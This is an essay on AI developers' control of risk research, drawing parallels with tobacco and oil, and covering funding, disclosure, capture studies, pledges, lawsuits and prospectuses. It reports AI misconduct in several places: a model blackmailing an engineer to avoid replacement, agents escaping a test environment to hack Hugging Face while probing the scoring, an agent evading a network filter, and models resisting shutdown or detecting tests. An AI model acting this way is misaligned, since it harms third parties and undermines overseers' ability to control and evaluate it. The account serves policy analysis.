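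The messages worked better on people who had underestimated the agreement most, including those on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists. This is evidence against the fear that such messages drive sceptics further away. But the participants volunteered online and answered immediately after reading one short message, so the experiment cannot show the effect of years of repetition, or how long the effect would last when others were repeating the opposite. Most people who learned that scientists agree barely changed their own view, which suggests that ignorance of the consensus explains only a small part of the public disagreement.

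### Which kinds of closure the climate dispute has reached

The scientific dispute over the cause of the warming has closed. The Energy Department's report did not reopen it, and even the EPA chose not to rely on the report.

The dispute has not fully closed among the American public. Most Americans accept that humans play some role in climate change, but only a modest majority considers human activity the main cause, and that majority depends on supporters of one party.

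The dispute has not closed in the courts, since no American judgment or settlement has established the oil companies' responsibility. A victory for the companies in *Suncor* could end many of the lawsuits without anyone deciding whether the public was deceived, and a victory for Boulder would only let its case proceed towards discovery and trial.

The United States also lacks policy closure, because the federal vehicle standards lasted through three presidencies and then ended. Some other countries are closer to it. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which sets binding limits on emissions, has survived several changes of government. But in 2025 the Conservative Party, which had supported the act's passage, promised to repeal it.

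## 2021–2026: AI developers as funders and sources of research on AI risk

Cigarette and oil companies could slow research on their products but not prevent it. Doll and Hill needed only hospital patients willing to answer questions, and the temperature records behind climate science were public. Researchers who study AI risk depend much more on AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers own the systems, decide who may examine them and do much of the testing themselves. Several of their leaders also say that the technology could be catastrophic, whereas cigarette companies spent decades denying that their products were dangerous.

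### Money, access and computing power

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known early study of the industry's money. It compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry and looked up the careers of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) reports the main result, that 88% of faculty in AI and 97% of those in AI ethics had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. The measure is broad, because a job years ago counts as much as a current grant, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a conclusion. But the Abdallas were partly concerned that funding helps companies find academics who already agree with them. Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection shows how that could bias a field even if every academic stayed honest.

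Some of the recent funding has been publicly disclosed. In 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas and invited responses. According to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company had received more than 400 responses by June and was considering whom to fund. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reports that OpenAI announced grants in August to organisations across the political spectrum, including the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute. Readers can take disclosed funding into account, and these recipients are unlikely to agree with one another. However, OpenAI chose the subject, which was the economic and social effects of AI and how to soften them.

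Developers have a bigger advantage in computing power. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Academics can download some models and examine their inner workings, but they can usually use the most capable ones only through a service the developer controls. If the developer withdraws a model, outside researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it. Independent testers also depend on developers for access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to test a model before release.

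Developers usually publish their own safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. These documents can include unflattering results. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model, in a fictional test scenario, usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But developers largely decide what to publish and when. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

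Developers' average score on a Stanford-led index of how much they disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed many of the questions. As in the models of selective sharing, a published test is hard to interpret without knowing how many others the company ran.

### The FrontierMath disclosure

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems it had commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians to measure how well AI systems reason. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its FrontierMath paper.

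The funding attracted little attention until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have insisted on telling the contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems to check OpenAI's results.

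When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems. The lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had released a different version from the one it tested in December and had probably allowed the earlier one more computing time, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But when OpenAI reported its score in December, readers had no way to know that it had paid for the test and held most of the answers. FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger, but developers and governments use tests of ability to judge when a system has become dangerous, so the same arrangement could do more harm in a safety test.

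### Who paid for the child-safety coalition

The claim that OpenAI secretly funded independent researchers seems to come from the headline of an article by Wilkins, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. The article itself is about child-safety groups and does not describe a payment to any research group, so it gives the claim little support. It relies on a report in the *San Francisco Standard*, which Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* also summarises.

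According to that report, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse policy proposals without telling them that OpenAI was paying for the campaign. At least two groups withdrew their support when they found out. OpenAI's connection to the campaign was partly public. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, had announced on 9 January that it and OpenAI were jointly backing a ballot measure on the subject. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company filed in California later that month, gives the coalition's registered name, which includes "sponsored by OpenAI". But people who received the coalition's emails were unlikely to look up the form.

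The episode resembles the Tobacco Institute's anonymous mailing of a magazine article in 1968 more than the work of the Council for Tobacco Research. The episode concerned present harms to users and the rules for preventing them, and it did not alter any scientific result. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026), OpenAI accepted a responsibility to be clear about its policy positions and how it advocates for them.

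Lobbying has also grown. Wilkins puts OpenAI's spending at about $3 million in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, each company's highest quarterly total. Both still spent much less than older technology companies such as Meta.

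### Counting signs of capture

Some researchers think the industry is doing to AI policy what cigarette companies did to tobacco policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, studied "capture", which happens when regulators come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and funding research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In those articles, the most common argument for lighter regulation was that rules stifle innovation.

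The number is easy to misread as an estimate of how much capture occurs. Birhane and colleagues write that their study does not try to measure that, although they say in their summary for the public that the work "pinpoints the growing threat" to the rule of law. They took 25 of the articles from a collection they had assembled on capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, sampled from a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the way they chose the articles made a large difference to the result.

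The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on.

The list also covers opposite kinds of behaviour. A company can count as capturing the debate by playing down risks or by exaggerating what its technology can do, and lobbying counts whether the company wants stricter rules or weaker ones. The list is therefore useful for describing how companies exert influence, but not for determining whether they are hiding a danger, exaggerating one or reporting it honestly.

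### Evidence in comments to US agencies

Companies could capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. This form of capture is easier to test, because if it is happening, companies' submissions should contain more evidence than other people's. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US agencies. They removed very short comments and mass mailings, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to find the sources each one cited.

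Longer comments cite more, so the researchers adjusted for length. Their estimates for a comment of typical length work out as follows:

| Who wrote the comment | Expected number of citations |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses also relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that their results complicate the claim that companies capture regulators by offering superior information in public comments. They also note that businesses cite little evidence while calling for evidence-based policy, and suggest that these calls may be a way to delay regulation.

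The data do not fully support the second conclusion. "Businesses" here means any company that commented, not only AI developers, and the firms that cited little may not be the ones that demanded evidence. Citation counts also don't measure quality, and a developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited laws more than three times as often as individual firms, so companies may rely on them to make arguments backed by citations. Companies can also influence officials in private meetings, which the data don't cover.

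### Whether to wait for more evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can serve the same purpose as the cigarette companies' calls for more research. They quote three similar statements in favour of waiting, made by a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, the climate sceptic Fred Singer in 1990, and members of Congress opposing a California AI bill in 2024.

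The similarity is striking but proves little, because whether waiting is reasonable depends on the evidence. By 1965, seven large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable data on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

The case for waiting also has supporters outside the industry. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. A rule based on a guess may restrict the wrong thing, delay useful products and be hard to repeal. Complicated rules may also favor large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers to handle them than small competitors can. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that regulators should first establish what risks AI adds to those of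 existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, but that doesn't invalidate his argument.

Casper and colleagues accept part of this case. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on a certain use, from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register a model, report accidents or allow outside testing. They say thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, companies have an incentive not to look for it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue them. Brown & Williamson's lawyers reasoned in much the same way in the 1980s.

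One practical way to tell an honest request for evidence from a delaying tactic may be to ask whether the person making it supports measures that would produce the evidence. Seventeen researchers who called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" in 2024 pass this test fairly well. A longer version of their article, which some of them published in *Science* in 2025, recommended more disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside testers and monitoring of harm after release. Casper and colleagues criticised the 2024 article as vague and found that five of the seventeen had not disclosed ties to companies, including Meta.

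### The claim that alarm is marketing

Other critics think developers exaggerate extreme risks. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts developers with the cigarette companies, which asked for more research on a present danger. He argues that AI executives talk about a future danger so that politicians will pay less attention to present harms such as discrimination and false information, and will conclude that only the developers can control what they have built.

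Developers stand to gain from some of their warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter warning that little time was left to prepare for cyberattacks by AI. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI, which some of the signatories sell. J. B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen replied that a threat serious enough for urgent government action was serious enough for binding rules on the companies (quoted in Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*). In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation.

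But the history fits Kayser-Bril's account less well. He points out that none of the executives who signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training actually paused. That letter came from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, and its best-known signatories included academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it. They signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that May, but in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman had already described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He therefore did not invent the warning to influence the AI Act, though he may have found it useful later.

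In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments testing the claim that extreme risks distract people from present ones. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which remained their greater concern. However, legislators, unlike survey respondents, may have to choose which risks to address because their time is limited.

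*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that safety techniques and evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This could happen even if the danger is real, nobody exaggerates it, and the techniques work, because a regulator who relies on a developer's tests also accepts the developer's choice of what to measure.

### The claim that donors manufactured the alarm

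David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, instead blames philanthropists for Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" created that distrust. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extreme AI risk. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

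The concentration of money is a fair concern, because industrial selection works the same way whoever provides the funds. A foundation that funds researchers who already worry about extinction could make that worry look more common than it is. Two of the donors, Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. The political groups on this side are not always open about their funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, uses a legal form that lets it conceal some of its donors.

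It is much less clear that the money changed public opinion. Sacks cited an international poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The share was also low in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where American donors have had less reason to campaign. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main subject. The $1 billion also includes technical research, so it doesn't measure spending on persuasion alone.

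Some in the AI industry also fund efforts to keep regulation light. The political fund Leading the Future has raised over $140 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Disagreement without manufactured doubt

Experts might also disagree because the evidence is thin. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

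The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether debate would shrink such differences. In 2023 it had 22 forecasters and AI specialists, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, debate for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the median sceptic at about 0.1%. They differed mainly in their general expectations about how quickly the world changes and how well people adapt, which a few years of data could not settle.

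Employers do not explain the pattern of disagreement well either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for Meta, yet Hinton fears that AI could escape human control and LeCun dismisses the idea. Bengio, who spent his career at a university, agrees with Hinton. Three people are a tiny sample, but their disagreement differs from the one over smoking in the 1960s, when tobacco company scientists privately agreed with the researchers their employers were contradicting.

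The evidence has improved since those surveys. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident shows that current systems can cause real damage that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could threaten humanity, the question experts disagree about most. If the evidence is thin partly because developers publish so little, then honest disagreement and company control of the evidence can both help explain the dispute.

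### Promises and costly acts

An observer can use Bayes' rule to judge from a company's actions whether it means its warnings, just as the simulated scientists used it to weigh their trials. Suppose she starts out thinking the company is as likely to be sincere as not. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would sign a public pledge, seeing the company sign raises the chance that it is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If 60% of sincere companies but 15% of insincere ones would stop training a valuable model, seeing it stop raises the chance from 50% to 80%. After a public scandal, perhaps 90% of sincere companies and 50% of insincere ones would stop, so seeing it stop would raise the chance only to 64%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a costly act is usually better evidence than a promise, and why it is weaker evidence when the company had little choice.

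The record of voluntary promises is mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team doing this research had never received that much. OpenAI had already disbanded the team. Like the promises in the Frank Statement, this one was largely within the company's power to keep. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their safety commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The scores measured what companies disclosed, so a company could have kept a promise without getting credit for it.

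In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the danger. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by the most cautious company may simply leave the others in front. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause offers little protection if it lapses when competitors are close.

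In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still matter if companies give it real access and let it publish its findings.

AI developers gave up more when they paused work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved outside tools. *The Wall Street Journal* reported soon afterwards that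 the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

An insincere company might have done much of this too. OpenAI's systems had already hacked into another company, and releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. The pauses were also temporary, and OpenAI kept its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on the market. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI believes its systems can misbehave in expensive ways than that it fears human extinction.

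Political donations can also be costly acts. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving Public First Action another $20 million to promote AI safeguards, for a total of $40 million. A critic could answer that Anthropic already follows many of the rules it supports, so those rules would mostly burden its rivals.

Some OpenAI employees spent their own money to help elect a politician who wanted to restrict their employer, which is harder to explain by self-interest. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future, which Brockman helps to fund, had spent $6 million through an affiliate to oppose him. According to Mission Local, two OpenAI employees gave a combined $205,000 to a group supporting Bores, another gave $200,000 to a second group, and 16 gave him $86,000 directly. These donations are good evidence that the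 employees are sincere, but they don't show that the employees are right or that the company's leaders agree with them.

Comparing a company's public and private statements is a better test, and the cigarette companies failed it. The few private records available from OpenAI's early days suggest that its founders were sincere. In 2015 emails disclosed through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman discussed whether anyone could stop the development of AI and concluded that they almost certainly could not. But those emails predate OpenAI's products and the billions of dollars that now depend on them. Outsiders have seen much less of what developers' scientists have told their managers about the systems on sale today.

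## 2023–2026: Lawsuits, disclosures, laws and public opinion in the dispute over AI risk

Lawsuits were the main way outsiders learned what cigarette companies thought in private. AI developers now face many lawsuits too, though most concern copyright or present harms to users rather than AI risk. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 suits against OpenAI alone by June 2026.

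### Lawsuits over harm to users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the lawsuit go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Her case therefore ended without a court deciding whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death, or a trial making the company's documents public.

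Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Announcing the suit, Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". The state also claims that ChatGPT is addictive, encourages self-harm and violence, and collects children's data without proper parental consent, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The suit followed an investigation into a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025. Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was not responsible for it. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

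Survivors and victims' families have sued separately in federal court. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues, among other defences, that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from the chatbot, and that ChatGPT is not a "product". The second defence matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone suing over a service usually has to prove carelessness. The plaintiffs have since rewritten their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

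OpenAI can blame the gunman's choice, as cigarette companies blamed the smoker's. But AI developers have lost a defence that other internet companies rely on. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, and Stan reports that courts have refused to apply it to chatbots, which write their own answers.

Lawsuits like these can compensate a family or force a company to treat children differently, because someone has already been hurt and a court can examine how. The payouts could be large. Meta offered $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety on its social networks, and Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* notes that Florida and New Mexico turned it down. But a ruling that a chatbot harmed a teenager would be little evidence of whether a future system could escape human control.

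### What the copyright cases exposed

Copyright holders have had more success in obtaining private records. In 2024 the magazine Mother Jones sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI systems on its articles, and in September 2026 it published extracts from a brief it had filed jointly with other publishers. When a colleague told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a way around the *New York Times* paywall, he replied "ah nice". An internal Microsoft document predicted that millions of people would soon regard the copying of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".

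The publishers also say that after they sued, OpenAI built a filter to stop its models from reproducing their articles, but not those of publishers who had not sued. They claim OpenAI did this to keep them from collecting evidence. Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, warned that the filter could amount to an "accidental cover up". A wish to avoid further copying could also explain the filter, but not why it covered only the plaintiffs.

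Mother Jones is a party to the case, its lawyers chose the quotations, and the original documents remain sealed. Context can change what a quotation means. For example, the magazine introduces the "theft" remark as Hecht's description of how the companies built their product, but in the longer passage it prints, Hecht is predicting what other people would think.

Even with those reservations, the case has shown that plaintiffs can use discovery to get internal information from AI developers. It has revealed how some executives talk about rules that stand in their way, which helps in judging whether to trust their promises. It has revealed much less about the dangers of AI, because lawyers in a copyright case ask for documents about copying. Copyright holders also have losses that a court can measure. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from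 pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

### Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened

An American plaintiff must normally show an injury that the defendant caused. In the tobacco lawsuits, smokers had cancer, and Mississippi had paid smokers' medical bills. Someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe in 2035 has no comparable injury yet, and a lawsuit might be of little use after the catastrophe.

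The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, a twentieth of the expected damage. Smaller accidents do not have this problem, because the company could pay for all of the damage.

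Some plaintiffs are trying to get around the lack of an injury. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to halt development of the most advanced models (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups claim they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the threat. This claim may explain why they sued in state court under California's unfair competition law. California's supreme court accepted diverted resources as an injury under that law in 2023, while the US Supreme Court took a stricter view of a similar argument in a federal case in 2024.

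The nonprofits' harder task will be proving that the danger is real and near enough to justify stopping an industry. They rely on cyberattacks that AI systems have already carried out and on the executives' own words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. This is evidence of what he believes, but a judge will need to know what he bases it on. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups also claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety.

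An individual made a similar attempt in Hawaii. In his Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he accuses the company of removing safety measures it once called essential, and says he relies on internal documents and former safety researchers.

State attorneys general are in a stronger position, because they can sue to protect the public without having been injured themselves. In late September Uthmeier asked the Florida court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his argument that the company's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Uthmeier's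 claim that this made his request a rare case of an injunction the defendants had endorsed. The court had not ruled on the motion by mid-November. If it grants the motion, it will have to decide who approves new models and by what standard, which legislatures usually leave to a specialised agency.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users. The states also want courts to stop the company from developing AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that such AI follows human values.

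California's suit of 16 November is the most closely tied to AI risk. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping from a test environment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Federal courts refused the Justice Department's request to take companies' profits in the tobacco case.

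The fight over evidence in California is already starting to resemble Minnesota's. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has tested either account. If the case reaches discovery, outsiders could learn what OpenAI's staff knew about its agents before July.

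### Employees who speak out

Jeffrey Wigand mattered in the 1990s because he could say that his chief executive had privately admitted what the company's head denied in public. Employees leaving AI developers seldom reveal such a contradiction. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Anthropic's leaders also say that AI could be catastrophic, but Coxon disagrees with them about whether a company that believes this should keep building it.

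His resignation is good evidence that some of the people closest to the technology are sincerely afraid. It gives outsiders little new information about the danger, because he described a belief, not an unpublished test result. An employee who wanted to reveal such a result would face more legal trouble. In May 2024 reporters found that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the story came out. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law, but a developer can take a grave risk without breaking any law.

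### Incident reports

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It later published a technical report and let METR conduct an independent review. Cigarette companies never did anything comparable. They paid outside scientists through the Council for Tobacco Research but did not invite critics to inspect what had gone wrong in their own laboratories.

However, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it entirely secret. OpenAI also decided what its investigators would see. A coalition of state attorneys general then demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. When an accident happens inside a developer's own network and harms no one else, outsiders may have no way of learning that it happened.

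### Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus that a company must file with the securities regulator before selling shares to the American public. In it, Anthropic warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also tells investors in the 335-page document that its models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to keep running (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

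Reporters had seen an earlier version of the prospectus in September. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a more specific admission that models may detect when Anthropic is testing them, which places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The company did not disclose its safety spending in the prospectus, though it had separately reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

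A prospectus is weak evidence that a company is sincere. Under American law, investors can sue if a company leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, but they cannot easily sue over a risk it disclosed. Lawyers therefore list almost everything, and Nolan notes that Anthropic's list includes the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as well as human extinction. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the section in the filing from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, was 50,400 words long, so length alone is not a good measure of how dangerous a product is.

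Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, treats controlling AI as a routine problem, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". Amodei's one-in-four estimate lends this some support, because an investor who reads that something "could" happen might reasonably imagine a much smaller chance.

### What a damaging document would contain

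A memo with the words "our product may kill people" would have been devastating for a cigarette company in 1965, but Anthropic has put a similar statement in its prospectus. To be as damaging now, an internal document would have to contradict a more specific claim than a general denial of danger.

It might show that a developer found a dangerous ability in testing and left it out of the published results, or that managers knew a safeguard did not work when they told regulators it did. Bonta's case depends on a contradiction of this kind. He claims OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The public record covers only OpenAI's statements. Internal messages could show whether employees saw the signs and ignored them.

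An internal document could also damage a company by showing that its executives fear AI less than they say in public. If an executive had written that talking about extinction helped keep legislators' attention off bias and copyright, that would support critics who regard the warnings as marketing. No such document has become public.

Public warnings also create a problem for plaintiffs. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks, yet it quotes the company's leaders saying that the risks are enormous. Both can be true, because a parent would not learn from a speech about superintelligence what a chatbot may say to a depressed teenager. Still, developers may argue that everyone had heard the warnings, as cigarette companies argued that smokers had.

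### The California report

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers take precautions against catastrophes. He then asked three academics and policy experts what to do instead. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. It is probably the most influential attempt so far to apply the history of tobacco and oil to AI.

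Bommasani and colleagues took the need for transparency from the history of tobacco, because the companies knew things about their product that smokers and legislators did not, and the truth came out only through decades of expensive litigation. They also pointed out that a weak federal warning label had blocked stronger state measures. Their lesson from the oil industry was the need for independent assessment. If outsiders had been able to check the companies' own climate projections in the 1980s, governments would have had better evidence and the companies would have had less room to exaggerate the uncertainty.

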